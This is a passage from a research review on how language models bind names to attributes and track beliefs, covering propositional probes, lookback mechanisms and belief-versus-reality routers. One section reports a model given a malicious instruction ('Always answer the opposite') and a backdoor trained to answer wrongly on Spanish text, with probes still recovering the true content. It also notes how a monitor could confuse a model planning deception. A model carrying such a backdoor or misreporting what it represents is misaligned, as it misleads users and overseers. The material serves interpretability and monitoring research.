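records which directions for names work together with which directions for countries. Singular value decomposition, H = USVᵀ, then ranks these pairs of directions by strength. The binding similarity between tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = Z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z_t

where Z_s and Z_t are the activations at layer 15, U contains the strongest 50 of the 5,120 directions for names, and S contains their strengths.

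Swapping these 50 directions between two people made the model exchange their countries. The swap worked for every pair in texts with three people, although the researchers had computed H from texts with two. DAS, trained on the same kind of two-person text, found subspaces that worked for swapping the first and second people but failed for the second and third.

### What the probes recovered

The table compares the probes with the model's own answers to questions about each text. "All six" is the share of texts with exactly the right set of propositions. "Overlap" is the number of correct propositions divided by the number of distinct propositions in the decoded and true sets combined, averaged over texts. A text with five right and one wrong scores 5/7, or 0.71.

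| Text | Answers, all six | Probes, all six | Answers, overlap | Probes, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, malicious instruction | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, malicious instruction | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, malicious instruction | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
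| Spanish stories, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The malicious instruction, "Always answer the opposite," ruined the model's answers but barely affected the probes. For the backdoor, Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer wrongly whenever the text was in Spanish, and the probes still recovered most of the propositions. The model had evidently represented the content of the text and then given answers that didn't match it.

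On ordinary stories, asking the model works better than using the probes. Much of the probes' shortfall comes from errors in detecting words. The food probe found exactly the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish stories. The binding step matters too, because replacing the subspace with 50 directions from DAS reduced the overlap on templates from 0.99 to 0.35, almost as low as with random directions.

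The probes still showed some gender bias, so stereotypes seem to affect how the model binds a gender to an occupation, as well as how it answers.

Feng and colleagues also tried texts that pair names and countries out of order, which can distinguish an abstract tag from an order label. One example introduces Alice and Bob as friends, then gives Bob's country before Alice's. The probes recovered the right set in 44% of these texts. Pairing by order alone would give 0% and pairing at random 25%, so the subspace carries both order and the binding the text expresses. In 78% of the failures, the probes gave both countries to the same person.

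### Propositions without holders

None of these propositions has a holder. If a text reports that Laura thinks Greg is a nurse, the method will detect "Laura", "Greg" and "nurse" and pair "nurse" with one of the names. It can return WorksAs(Greg, nurse), which states Laura's opinion as fact, or WorksAs(Laura, nurse), which the text doesn't support. It cannot return Thinks(Laura, WorksAs(Greg, nurse)), because it builds propositions from one name and one attribute. It also gives each detected attribute to only one name, so if two people share an attribute that the text mentions once, it would miss one of them.

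Opacity could also cause trouble. "The former" and "the latter" had the same binding vectors as the people they referred to. This is useful for facts, which are true of a person however that person is described. But if the model likewise gave the man in the brown hat and the man at the beach the same tag, the tag could not indicate which description Ralph's suspicion depends on.

Dai and colleagues propose using their 2026 subspace, which has separate numbers for entity and relation, for the same kind of monitoring. This could remove the need to guess the relation from the kind of word, but the subspace has no number for a holder either.

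Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, considers propositional probes suggestive but far from open-ended. He argues that researchers need to identify attitudes as well as propositions, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal. He is concerned with the system's own attitudes, but when a model reads about Anna and Ben, researchers also have to find out whether an attitude belongs to the model or to someone in the text.

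### Four tests of shared machinery

A model could use the same kind of tag to link "red" to Ben whether red is the colour of his hat or the colour he thinks the cup is. It could then use a separate mechanism to mark the second as a belief. In that case, attributes and beliefs would share part of their machinery, and four kinds of evidence can help show how much.

A researcher could measure the difference between the two people's tags in "Anna has a blue hat, Ben has a red hat" and use it to swap the holders' tags in "Anna thinks the cup is blue, Ben thinks it is red". If the model uses the same tags in both sentences, it should then answer that Anna thinks the cup is red and Ben thinks it is blue. Feng and Steinhardt's tags for coloured shapes worked fairly well for people and countries, so transfer to beliefs is plausible. Success would show that the model can match a holder to a value with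 a tag it also uses for hats. It would not show that the model represents red as something Ben *thinks*, because a model that stored red as one more attribute of Ben would give the same result. The tags might also just mark the order of mention, so some texts should mention the holders and colours in different orders.

To test for a shared subspace, the researcher finds the directions that control answers about hats and swaps the same directions in texts about beliefs. If the answers change as predicted, those directions affect answers in both kinds of text, but they might encode only the colour. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes activations as combinations of fillers, such as words, and the roles they fill, as in Smolensky's scheme. Probes constructed from one set of filler codes, with only the role changed, largely matched probes trained separately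 for each role. "Red" could likewise have the same code in Ben's hat and Ben's belief, even if the model binds the colour to Ben quite differently in each case. The swap therefore has to change which person each colour is bound to without changing the colours.

An intervention can also change a model's answer without changing the binding behind it. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied sentences about who did what to whom in three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Pushing activations along a direction fitted to an entity's role shifted which entity two of the models named as the actor. If the push had changed the binding, it should also have changed the difference between sentences in which that entity acted and sentences in which it was acted upon, but it changed this difference no more than control pushes did.

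In their study, linear probes recovered the roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream. The probes did worse on a small subspace that researchers can translate into words than on a random subspace of the same size. A monitor that relied on the translatable subspace could confuse a model planning to deceive its user with a user planning to deceive the model.

Researchers could identify the attention heads that retrieve the colour of Ben's hat, then replace those heads' outputs when the model processes texts about beliefs. If this redirects the answers, the same heads move the information in both cases. However, a head that copies whatever it attends to would pass this test even if a different mechanism determined where it attends. A comparison with an unrelated task, such as looking up a number under a key, would show whether the heads do anything specific to binding. Finding different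 heads for beliefs would also be inconclusive, because two sets of heads can be largely interchangeable, like those for original and added objects in the box texts.

Researchers can also test for shared machinery by checking whether a model makes the same kinds of errors on both tasks when it has many items to track. This test needs only the model's answers, so it works on models whose activations researchers cannot see. With 20 people and 20 hats, a model that relies on imprecise position information should sometimes give the colour of a neighbour's hat, especially in the middle of the list. If it makes the same kind of mistake with 20 people's opinions of a cup, shared machinery becomes more likely. A general fall in accuracy is much weaker evidence, because two separate mechanisms could both become less accurate with many similar items.

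When asked what Ben thinks, a model can also wrongly give the cup's real colour, an error that has no equivalent in questions about hats. If this error becomes more common as holders are added, but the model rarely confuses one holder with another, then it probably still links each holder to the right colour but fails to separate belief from reality.

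## Lookbacks: the believer as part of an address

Prakash and colleagues (preprint May 2025, ICLR 2026) give the most detailed account of how a language model finds the value that goes with a particular believer. Their dataset, CausalToM, consists of short stories that follow one pattern. Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes is in one of the containers.

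The right answer is "coffee" if the question is about Carla and the cup, but "unknown" if it is about Bob and the cup, because nothing in the story says that Bob saw Carla fill it. The prompt includes the rule that characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe. In a second setting, the story also says who can observe whom. For example, if Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his, Bob believes that the cup contains coffee.

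In CausalToM, any character, container or drink can change without affecting the others. Earlier tests did not allow this. In one story from BigToM, an established benchmark, opening a gate releases water, so the flood that follows makes no sense if the gate stays closed.

They tested 15 models. The table gives the accuracy of six.

| Model | Nobody's view stated | Story says who sees whom |
|---|---|---|
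| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Only the last three models exceeded 80% in both settings, so Prakash and colleagues chose these for their interchange interventions.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

The same pattern of computation, called the lookback, appears several times. It starts with a source, a piece of reference information such as Carla's ordering ID, which the model copies to two later tokens. At the first of these tokens, the copy acts as an address and is stored alongside other information, the payload. At the second, the copy acts as a pointer. An attention head at the second token matches the pointer to the address and fetches the payload.

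The match takes place in the comparison of queries and keys. If p is the pointer and a is the address, the head's attention weight is proportional to

exp((W_Q p) · (W_K a) / √d)

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices with which the head computes queries and keys, and d is the length of those vectors. The pointer and the address therefore don't have to be identical, as long as the two matrices turn them into vectors with a large dot product.

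A model that reads from left to right processes the earlier text before it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that it is therefore useful for the model to store addresses next to information that might be needed later, and to fetch the information only when a question requires it.

When the story doesn't say who can see whom, the model answers with two lookbacks in a row. In the example, with a question about Carla and the cup, they work like this:

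1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
2. It copies the IDs of the character and the container to the drink's token. The token "coffee" now holds the address (second character, second container), with "second drink" as the payload.
3. The question produces the pointer (second character, second container) at the last token. This matches the address at "coffee" and fetches "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this step the binding lookback.
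4. "Second drink" now acts as a pointer itself. It matches the ordering ID at "coffee" and fetches the word. This is the answer lookback.

The believer's only role in this algorithm is to supply half of an address.

### Layer by layer in Llama-3-70B

Llama-3-70B has 80 layers. Swaps at each layer showed where the model holds each item.

| Layers | Tokens | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers | Their ordering IDs, the source |
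| 33–38 | Drinks | The address and the drink's ordering ID |
| 34–52 | Last token | The ordering ID of the right drink |
| After 56 | Last token | The right drink |

The decisive evidence is the swap at the last token, which made the model say "beer", the answer in neither run. In the original story, the first drink is beer and Carla's is coffee. In the counterfactual story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Both stories end with the question about Carla and the cup. If the swapped vector had carried Carla's name, the model would have looked her up in the original story and said "coffee". The answer "beer" is what a vector carrying "first drink" would produce.

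After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea" in all 80 samples. So the model must replace the drink's position in the ordering with the drink itself between layers 52 and 56.

To find the addresses, the researchers reversed the two sentences of the original story and kept the drinks. They then replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with those at the same words in the reversed story, so that only the words' place in the order changed. At layers 33 to 38, this made the model answer "beer" to the question about Carla and the cup, as the algorithm predicts, because "beer" now held the address (second character, second container).

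Next they changed the ordering IDs at the characters and containers while keeping the vectors at the drinks fixed. "Carla" now carried the ID of a first character, so the question produced a pointer that matched the address at "beer", and the model output "beer". When they let the vectors at the drinks change too, the effect disappeared. The algorithm also predicts this, since the pointer and the address both come from the source and changed together. A model that simply looked up the name "Carla" would probably not behave this way.

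All of these swaps change the character's ID and the container's ID together, so a model that used only the container's ID would produce the same results. Another experiment used questions that pair a character with the other character's container, for which the answer is "unknown". Swapping only the characters' ordering IDs made the model name a drink instead, so the ID of the character in the question also helps select the value.

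In the preprint by Prakash and colleagues, swapping a 14-dimensional subspace at the drinks was enough to redirect the answer, as was swapping a 167-dimensional one at the characters and containers. Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results, but in those models the researchers swapped only whole vectors, to limit computation.

The evidence for the matching step is weaker. The researchers compared the answer pointer's subspace with the weights of the attention heads and found that heads in later layers read from it. But they did not change queries and keys separately to see whether attention moves. That test would be worth running because Oh and Demberg found little sign of simple tag matching in two other Llama models.

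### When Bob can see Carla

Once the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the algorithm above gives the wrong answer. The question about Bob and the cup produces the pointer (first character, second container), which matches no address, but the right answer is now "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this case. The model creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the question's tokens as a pointer. By matching the pointer to the address, the model retrieves information about the character Bob can see.

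To test this, they took stories in which the character could not see the other's action, so the answer was "unknown", and swapped in activations from stories in which he could see it. They recorded the layers at which the model began to name the drink.

| Tokens swapped | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who sees whom | 10–23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
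| Both | From 10 onwards |

Neither single swap works at layers 24 to 31. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the pointer and the address. By layer 24, the model has already copied the pointer over to the question, so a swap at the visibility sentence changes only the address, and a swap at the question changes only the pointer.

The gap fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. If the model moved the information to the question over several layers, any single swap might also replace too little of it to change the answer. Changing the queries and keys at layers 24 to 31 could distinguish the two explanations.

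The payload is even less certain. With only two characters, "the person Bob can see" and "the other person" are the same, so a payload that encoded only "Bob knows about the other container" would also turn "unknown" into "coffee". Prakash and colleagues suspect that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID, which the model could use to find the right drink. As evidence, they blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to the first one and to the sentence about the observed character's action. Blocking either reduced the IIA, and the IIA stayed low beyond layer 15, where the characters' ordering IDs have already formed. The second visibility sentence therefore seems to collect something more from those sentences, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

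Stories with three characters could answer this question, because Bob might see Carla but not Dana. All three models could handle stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks when the story didn't say who sees whom, and swaps in Qwen2.5-14B showed the same two lookbacks as before. None of the models reliably solved the stories that did say who sees whom, so there was no consistent behaviour to study.

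### The same steps in BigToM

The researchers repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, whose stories are more varied and include false beliefs. They gave Llama-3-70B a story followed by a question about a character from a different story, and the model answered "unknown". They then replaced the vector at the character's name in the question with the one from a run in which the question followed its own story. At layers 9 to 28, this made the model answer with a state from the story it was given. An ordering ID explains this well, because "first character" applies to any story, even one that doesn't contain the name.

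The last token also behaved as it had in CausalToM. In one pair, the right answer was "almond milk" in the original story and "thrilling plot" in the counterfactual one. After a swap at layers 33 to 51, the model answered "oat milk", the other state in the original story. When the swap came after layer 59, it answered "thrilling plot". The visibility swaps also followed a similar pattern. They had effects up to layer 17 at the visibility sentence and after layer 26 at the question.

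The "oat milk" result is striking because the two stories share only their structure, but it is harder to interpret than the "beer" result. BigToM's stories describe a state and then a change to it, so the first state is also the one an uninformed character believes still holds. The vector may have carried "first state", or equally "the state before the change" or even "this character missed the change".

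Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They also found that the answer pointer occupies significantly different subspaces in the two datasets, which limits the evidence further. A probe fitted to one set of belief stories may well fail on the other, even though the model goes through the same steps in both. Feng and Steinhardt's binding tags, by contrast, partly transferred from coloured shapes to people and countries.

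### Belief tracking or triple binding?

There is a strong case that models use the same machinery to track beliefs and to bind ordinary attributes. The believer's tag is an ordering ID, the same kind of tag that Dai and colleagues found in texts about boxes. The model stores it at the last item of the group, as it does for ordinary attributes. On their project page, Prakash and colleagues note that their 2024 study of boxes found a step similar to the answer lookback. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the lookback as a general pattern in how models retrieve bound items.

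The pattern also appears when the input includes images. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B a row of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside the star. They then replaced the last token's vector with one from a run with a different image and question. Up to layer 20, the replacement did not change the answer. At layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter in the original image that was in the same position as the other image's answer. From layer 30 on, it gave the other image's letter. These are the same stages that produced "coffee", "beer" and "tea" in Llama-3-70B.

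Gandikota and colleagues also ran the test that is missing for CausalToM. At the word for the shape, they replaced the queries of a few attention heads, which changed the shape the model looked for in 81% of cases. Replacing the keys made the model use the other image's layout in 83% of cases, and replacing both moved the pointer to the other image's panel in 95%. These images involve no beliefs, so a model can find and follow a pointer without any notion of belief.

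CausalToM may not test belief at all. In the stories that don't say who sees whom, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" always has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" A model can answer by binding each character, container and drink into a triple, and saying "unknown" when the character and the container aren't in the same triple. The paper's own pseudocode for this setting uses such triples and has no variable for belief, though it omits the step that would output "unknown".

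Visibility makes the task harder, because Bob can now have a belief about a cup he never touched. The accuracies suggest that handling visibility is a separate ability. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 95% of the time without visibility and 72% with it, and with three characters the larger models could do only the version without it. Still, a database with the rule "Bob may read Carla's entries" would also give the right answers.

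More important, no character in CausalToM ever holds a false belief. Each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it. *False-Belief Tasks*, an online note on test design, argues that solving an item is not evidence of belief tracking if a shortcut can solve it too. It recommends pairs of items in which the answer based on the character's belief and the answer based on reality are swapped, which CausalToM lacks. Prakash and colleagues conclude that they have mapped how the model processes "partial knowledge and false beliefs", but their main experiments cover only partial knowledge, and their only results on false beliefs are the preliminary ones from BigToM.

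One reply is that belief tracking is mostly a matter of keeping track of who saw what. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. They had GPT-4o translate each story into a formal list of actions, ran the actions through an ordinary program, and gave GPT-4o the resulting record of states along with the question. Accuracy rose from 61% to 88% on one benchmark, where people score 83%, and from 42% to 89% on another, where people score 94%. They conclude, more sceptically, that such benchmarks mainly test parsing and state tracking rather than reasoning about beliefs.

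But their program also records which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard, so they count as state tracking much of what a model needs to work out a belief. Still, when Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the remaining errors, they attributed 27 to faulty reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations, even though the record was correct.

On balance, "triple binding" is the better description of the results without visibility. The visibility lookback is plausibly a first piece of belief tracking, though nobody has yet identified its contents. Two tests would make the evidence much stronger. The first would ask what Carla put in the cup and swap the subspace that was identified using questions about her belief, to show whether the model treats the two questions differently. In the second, Carla would refill the cup with tea after Bob had seen the coffee and left,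 so the model would have to keep track of two drinks for one cup and use the character to choose between them.

The ordering IDs may also become less useful as the number of characters grows. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the lookback experiments used only two or three groups and always asked for the last item in a group, and that retrieval by position works well under these conditions. In a story with 20 characters, the model might rely more on the believer's name, which would make the address different from the one in CausalToM.

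CausalToM also contains no outright statements of belief, such as "Anna thinks the cup is blue." *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* compares stated beliefs with beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw. Changing whom the character saw changed the answer for 99% of the inferred beliefs and had almost no effect on the stated ones. On that account, the model doesn't need a visibility lookback to bind a stated value to its holder. The visibility lookback is thus a way to work out what someone believes, and the model must use some other means to mark the result as a belief rather than a fact. A subspace at the question that selects between belief and reality may be closely related to the lookback's pointer, but no one has tested this on the queries and keys.

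## Belief and reality: where the value is held and where the perspective is chosen

Suppose a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It now has two colours for one cup, and the right answer depends on whether the question is about Anna's belief or about reality. The model could store "blue" already marked as Anna's belief and "red" as a fact. Or it could store both colours in the same neutral form and choose between them based on the question.

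Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han investigated this in two papers from July 2026. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* covers only belief. In the companion paper, they extend the method to paintings, dreams, the past and other contexts in which things differ from present reality. Their evidence favours neutral storage. They use "value slot" for the subspace that holds the colour and "router" for the subspace at the question that selects Anna's view or reality.

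### Items that copying cannot solve

A model that always gave the latest colour would correctly answer a question about the cup in this text but get Anna's belief wrong. Models without instruction tuning tended to answer this way, so the researchers put four worked examples in the prompt, worded so that a model could not exploit them with a copying rule. The models they then studied answered 82% to 100% of the belief questions correctly and gave the real colour instead in at most 3% of cases.

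The examples did not help a model with 3 billion parameters, which learned from them to answer by the order of the clauses. Models of this size had also failed the test with two painters without examples, but four examples raised this model's score on it to 87% in either order. So the model could infer what a character believed from what she saw, but it could not keep a belief separate from a conflicting fact.

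### One slot for both colours

To find where the model holds the colour, the researchers applied DAS at the colour word. They learned a subspace that controls the answer about Anna's belief, then swapped the same directions at the colour word for reality and asked about reality. They scored the transfer as

transfer = (effect on the other answer − effect of a random subspace) ÷ (effect on its own answer − effect of a random subspace)

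If the swap changes 98% of answers about belief and 90% of answers about reality, and swapping a random subspace changes 3%, the transfer is (90 − 3)/(98 − 3), or 0.92. A transfer of 1 means the subspace controls both answers equally well.

The transfer was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B. It was 0.94 in Qwen2.5-14B when the texts described materials instead of colours. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed between 0.80 and 0.97 at five layers from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model.

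These scores are less surprising than they look. The subspaces for belief and reality share about three directions, the minimum needed to place the four possible colour answers at equal distances from one another. A subspace that encoded only which colour word the text used would therefore transfer equally well, whether or not the model had bound the colour to anyone.

The result counts against the idea that the model stores believed colours separately from real ones. It also means that a monitor that read only the value slot would detect "blue" and "red" but not which one the text presents as true.

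A probe at the colour word can nevertheless distinguish belief from reality without error, so information about the frame must be present outside the slot. The model may well use this information. The slot behaves like a lookback's payload, and the frame information could be part of the address stored with it. Swapping only the frame information between "blue" and "red" would test this. If it is part of the address, the model should then answer that Anna believes the cup is red.

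The slot may also control only what the model reports. In the experiment with a rule that assigns objects to people by colour, Steele and colleagues also trained a subspace on the rule's conclusion. Changing this subspace in Qwen2.5-3B changed the conclusion in every item, but changed the reported colour in only 32%. So an intervention may change what a model says Anna believes without changing what it predicts she will do, which is what the Sally–Anne test measures.

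### Stated and inferred beliefs

A text can state Anna's belief or leave the model to infer it, for example by saying that Anna sees Ben paint the cup blue. In Mistral-7B and two Qwen models, only inferred beliefs depended on what the character saw.

Stated and inferred beliefs nevertheless fill the same slot. A subspace trained on either kind also controlled the other, with transfer between 0.74 and 1.00 in models from three families. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was an exception, with transfer of 0.89 from inferred to stated beliefs but only 0.47 from stated to inferred. Instruction tuning may have added directions that matter only for inference, although OLMo-2-7B-Instruct showed no such imbalance. Because the values are colour words in both cases, the scores could also reflect little more than a shared code for colours.

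A character's stated belief can conflict with what she later sees. In 80 items given to GPT-4o-mini, the text stated a character's belief about an object's colour and then described someone painting the object another colour. When the character saw this, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. When she did not, it kept the stated colour 84% of the time. When the text restated the belief after she had seen the painting, the model always gave the restated colour. A model needs roughly this rule when Carla repaints the cup after Anna has left, but the test does not show how GPT-4o-mini carries it out.

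### The router

To find where the model chooses between the two colours, the researchers moved information from a second text, which they call an anchor. The anchor concerns a different object in a different colour, for example a plate that Anna believes is white. The experiment works like this:

1. The model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is really red, followed by a question that names no perspective. It usually answers "red", because all the models tend to default to reality.
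2. The researchers run the anchor and save the activation at its last token.
3. They swap part of this activation, along eight learned directions, into the last token of the original question.
4. If the swapped part carries a colour, the model should answer "white". If it carries a choice of perspective, the model should answer "blue".

The answer always changed to "blue", never to "white". The reverse swap, from an anchor about reality into a question that the model would otherwise answer from Anna's perspective, always produced the cup's real colour. The swapped part therefore selects a value from the original text rather than carrying one over.

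Belief and reality have different routers. The table shows how far a subspace trained on one frame controls the other, first at the colour word and then at the question. For the routers, it gives the larger of the two effects, belief on reality or reality on belief.

| Subspace | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value slot | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Router | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

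Before running the Mistral and OLMo experiments, the researchers decided to count the routers as separate if this score stayed below 0.30. The highest score in any model was 0.28.

Deletion experiments suggest that the models use their routers even when nothing is swapped. As in OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router from Qwen2.5-7B reduced its accuracy on belief from 60% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced its accuracy on reality from 77% to 2%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

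One control failed in the Qwen models. Adding the belief router to a question that already asked about belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. The researchers attribute this to anchor activations that differ slightly from those the model normally produces at such questions. Grant and colleagues warn about this kind of side effect. The evidence is firmer for larger models. Qwen2.5-14B answered accurately enough for the experiment on all five sets of items the researchers drew, but Qwen2.5-7B did so on only one.

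*Mechanist*, from a separate research group, found a similar division in attention heads. AI agents designed and ran the experiments, which tested Pythia-1B on texts in which someone believes something false, such as that antibiotics treat malaria. Disabling one head cut accuracy on the person's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 71%. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief to 100%. However, the model has to supply the facts from its training, whereas Anna's text states both colours. Different heads might be necessary in *Mechanist*'s tests only because one answer comes from the text and the other from the weights.

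The experiments locate the router at a token and a range of layers, but not in particular heads, so its link to the lookback's pointer remains untested.

### Mental spaces

Steele and colleagues take their wider question from linguistics. In *Mental Spaces*, Gilles Fauconnier describes mental spaces as partial assemblies that people construct as they think and talk. A "space builder", such as "he thinks", "maybe" or "if", opens a new space and connects it to existing ones.

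In one of his examples, Achilles chases a tortoise. He thinks it is slow and that he will catch it, but it is fast. If it had been slow, he would have caught it. The tortoise is fast in the base space, slow in the space of Achilles' beliefs, and slow and caught in the counterfactual space. These three counterparts of one tortoise can differ because identity across spaces does not require shared features.

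Logicians usually treat belief, possibility and tense separately, because they follow different rules. Opacity, the problem Quine raised with Ralph and the spy, is one reason to set belief apart. Fauconnier explains opacity with a general Access Principle, by which a description of something in one space can pick out its counterpart in another. Suppose Ursula meets James Bond, introduced to her as a wealthy tea importer, and finds him handsome. "Ursula thinks the top British spy is handsome" is true if the description comes from the speaker's space, although Ursula would not put it that way. According to Fauconnier, the same ambiguity arises with films, past times and counterfactuals, so belief needs no mechanism of its own.

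### One subspace for many contexts

Steele and colleagues tested whether language models work this way. Their texts use nine space builders: a painting, a belief, a dream, a film, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical, a possibility and reported speech. In one text, the cup is blue in reality and green in the painting, and the final sentence is "Consider the cup." At this last mention of the cup, probes on Qwen2.5-3B decoded the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%, compared with 25% for guessing.

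The model's mark for a context is fairly abstract. A direction that separated the painting from reality at the word "cup" also separated them at "bowl", with 88% to 100% accuracy. A direction that separated a film from reality for some properties, such as hair or wealth, also worked for others, such as height, 83% of the time in Qwen2.5-3B and 89% in Pythia-2.8b.

For the causal test, the researchers used DAS at the last mention of the object to learn a subspace that selects the value in one kind of context, such as "if things were different, the flower would be white". They then applied the same subspace to other kinds, such as "Alice believes the flower is green" or "yesterday the flower was blue". The table shows how often swapping the activations in this subspace made the model give the alternative value. The transfer index corrects for the success rate of random subspaces, which worked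 in 28% to 38% of cases.

| Model | Same kind of context | Other kinds | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 |

All three averages are above the 0.70 threshold the researchers had set in advance, though individual runs fell as low as 0.67 for Qwen and 0.66 for Falcon3. The researchers later added sentences about the future, and a subspace trained on the past controlled these too, in 81% to 90% of cases. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred least well.

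It is less clear what the shared subspace represents. Each of these texts contains reality and one alternative to it, so a subspace that encoded only "the value that isn't real" would succeed in every cell of the table without representing belief, the past or a painting specifically.

The choice of models also limits the result. Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B all failed the earlier test with two painters. They can select between two values stated in a text, but without worked examples none of them reliably tracked what a character had seen. The transfer therefore shows a shared way of selecting stated values, and extending that finding to inferred beliefs requires evidence from larger models. Steele and colleagues provide some of this evidence. In Qwen2.5-14B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, stated and inferred values also share a slot for paintings and hypotheticals.

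### No special boundary around belief

The shared subspace still reflects differences in meaning. Steele and colleagues sorted the contexts into four groups: belief with reported speech, hypotheticals with possibilities, the past with yesterday, and paintings with films and dreams. Probes trained on one context reached 89% to 92% accuracy on others in the same group and 53% to 76% on contexts in other groups. Belief was no further from hypotheticals than the groups generally were from one another, so the probe results gave no evidence that belief is especially distinct.

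Steele and colleagues take this as support for Fauconnier, and it does support his claim that one operation opens many kinds of context. But it provides little evidence about opacity, because none of the texts describes the same person or thing in two ways. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether a model would replace "the wealthy tea importer" with "the top British spy" inside Ursula's belief. A model could use the same router to select beliefs and films and still make that mistake in only one of them. Most groups also contain only two contexts, so the researchers could have missed a modest boundary.

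### Contexts inside other contexts

Speakers can put one context inside another, as in "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", which places a belief in the past. The text may add that she now believes it is red. Steele and colleagues applied both interventions to such texts. Past and present beliefs used the same value slot at the colour word but separate routers at the question, and neither router had any control over the answer about the other belief.

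They found the same pattern in pictures within pictures and in a painting within a belief. The table compares each nested context with the simpler one it builds on. For the routers, it again gives the larger of the two directions.

| Nested context | Transfer at the value slot | Transfer between routers |
|---|---|---|
| Past belief | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Painting of a photograph | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Photograph of a painting | 0.89 | 0.02 |
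| Painting in a belief | 0.97 | 0.02 |

These routers are relevant when Anna changes her mind. If the model can select her earlier view separately from her present one, it needn't overwrite the old belief. But DAS trained to separate past from present belief will find whatever distinguishes them, so the experiment cannot show whether the new router combines a part for "past" with a part for "belief" or is a single unit.

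"Might believe" was an exception. When a text said that someone might believe the cup is blue but actually believes it is red, even capable models gave the possible belief only 4% to 62% of the time and mostly answered with the actual belief.

The separate routers seem to conflict with the earlier transfer from hypotheticals to beliefs, but the texts may require different choices. When a text describes reality and one alternative, a model only has to select what isn't real. Past and present beliefs are both alternatives to reality, so selecting "not real" would leave two candidates.

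### Beliefs about beliefs

The simplest nested belief is second-order, a belief about someone's belief. In *Belief-reality separation*, one character has a false belief about a colour, a second character knows the truth, and the model has to identify what the second thinks the first believes. Both colours appear in the text in random order, so guessing between them gives 50% accuracy.

Models without instruction tuning failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, mostly by giving the true colour. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% without instruction tuning and 94% with it. But the untuned model answered almost perfectly when the prompt led it through two steps, first to one character's belief and then to the other character's view of that belief.

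In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on ordinary beliefs controlled second-order beliefs at 0.90, and the reverse transfer was 1.00. However, the second character is right about what the first believes, so "What does Ben think Anna believes?" has the same answer as "What does Anna believe?", and the subspaces would match even if the model ignored Ben.

A deception story with three values is more informative because it gives the two questions different answers. In Qwen2.5-14B, the second-order belief had its own router, with no transfer to or from the router for ordinary belief. The researchers call their work on second-order belief preliminary, and the evidence for this router comes from one model.

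You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, show how much such shortcuts matter. Suppose the question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, that one event gives the answer at every level. To detect this, they shorten the question to Amy alone, then Amy and Ben, and so on. If s_j is the latest event that settles the question with the first j people, a question with k people has the effective order

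r = number of different events among s₁, s₂, …, s_k

In the cake example, r is 1 even though the question names four people. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an established benchmark, have an effective order of four.

You et al. wrote 1,000 questions in which every level depends on a different event. The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning.

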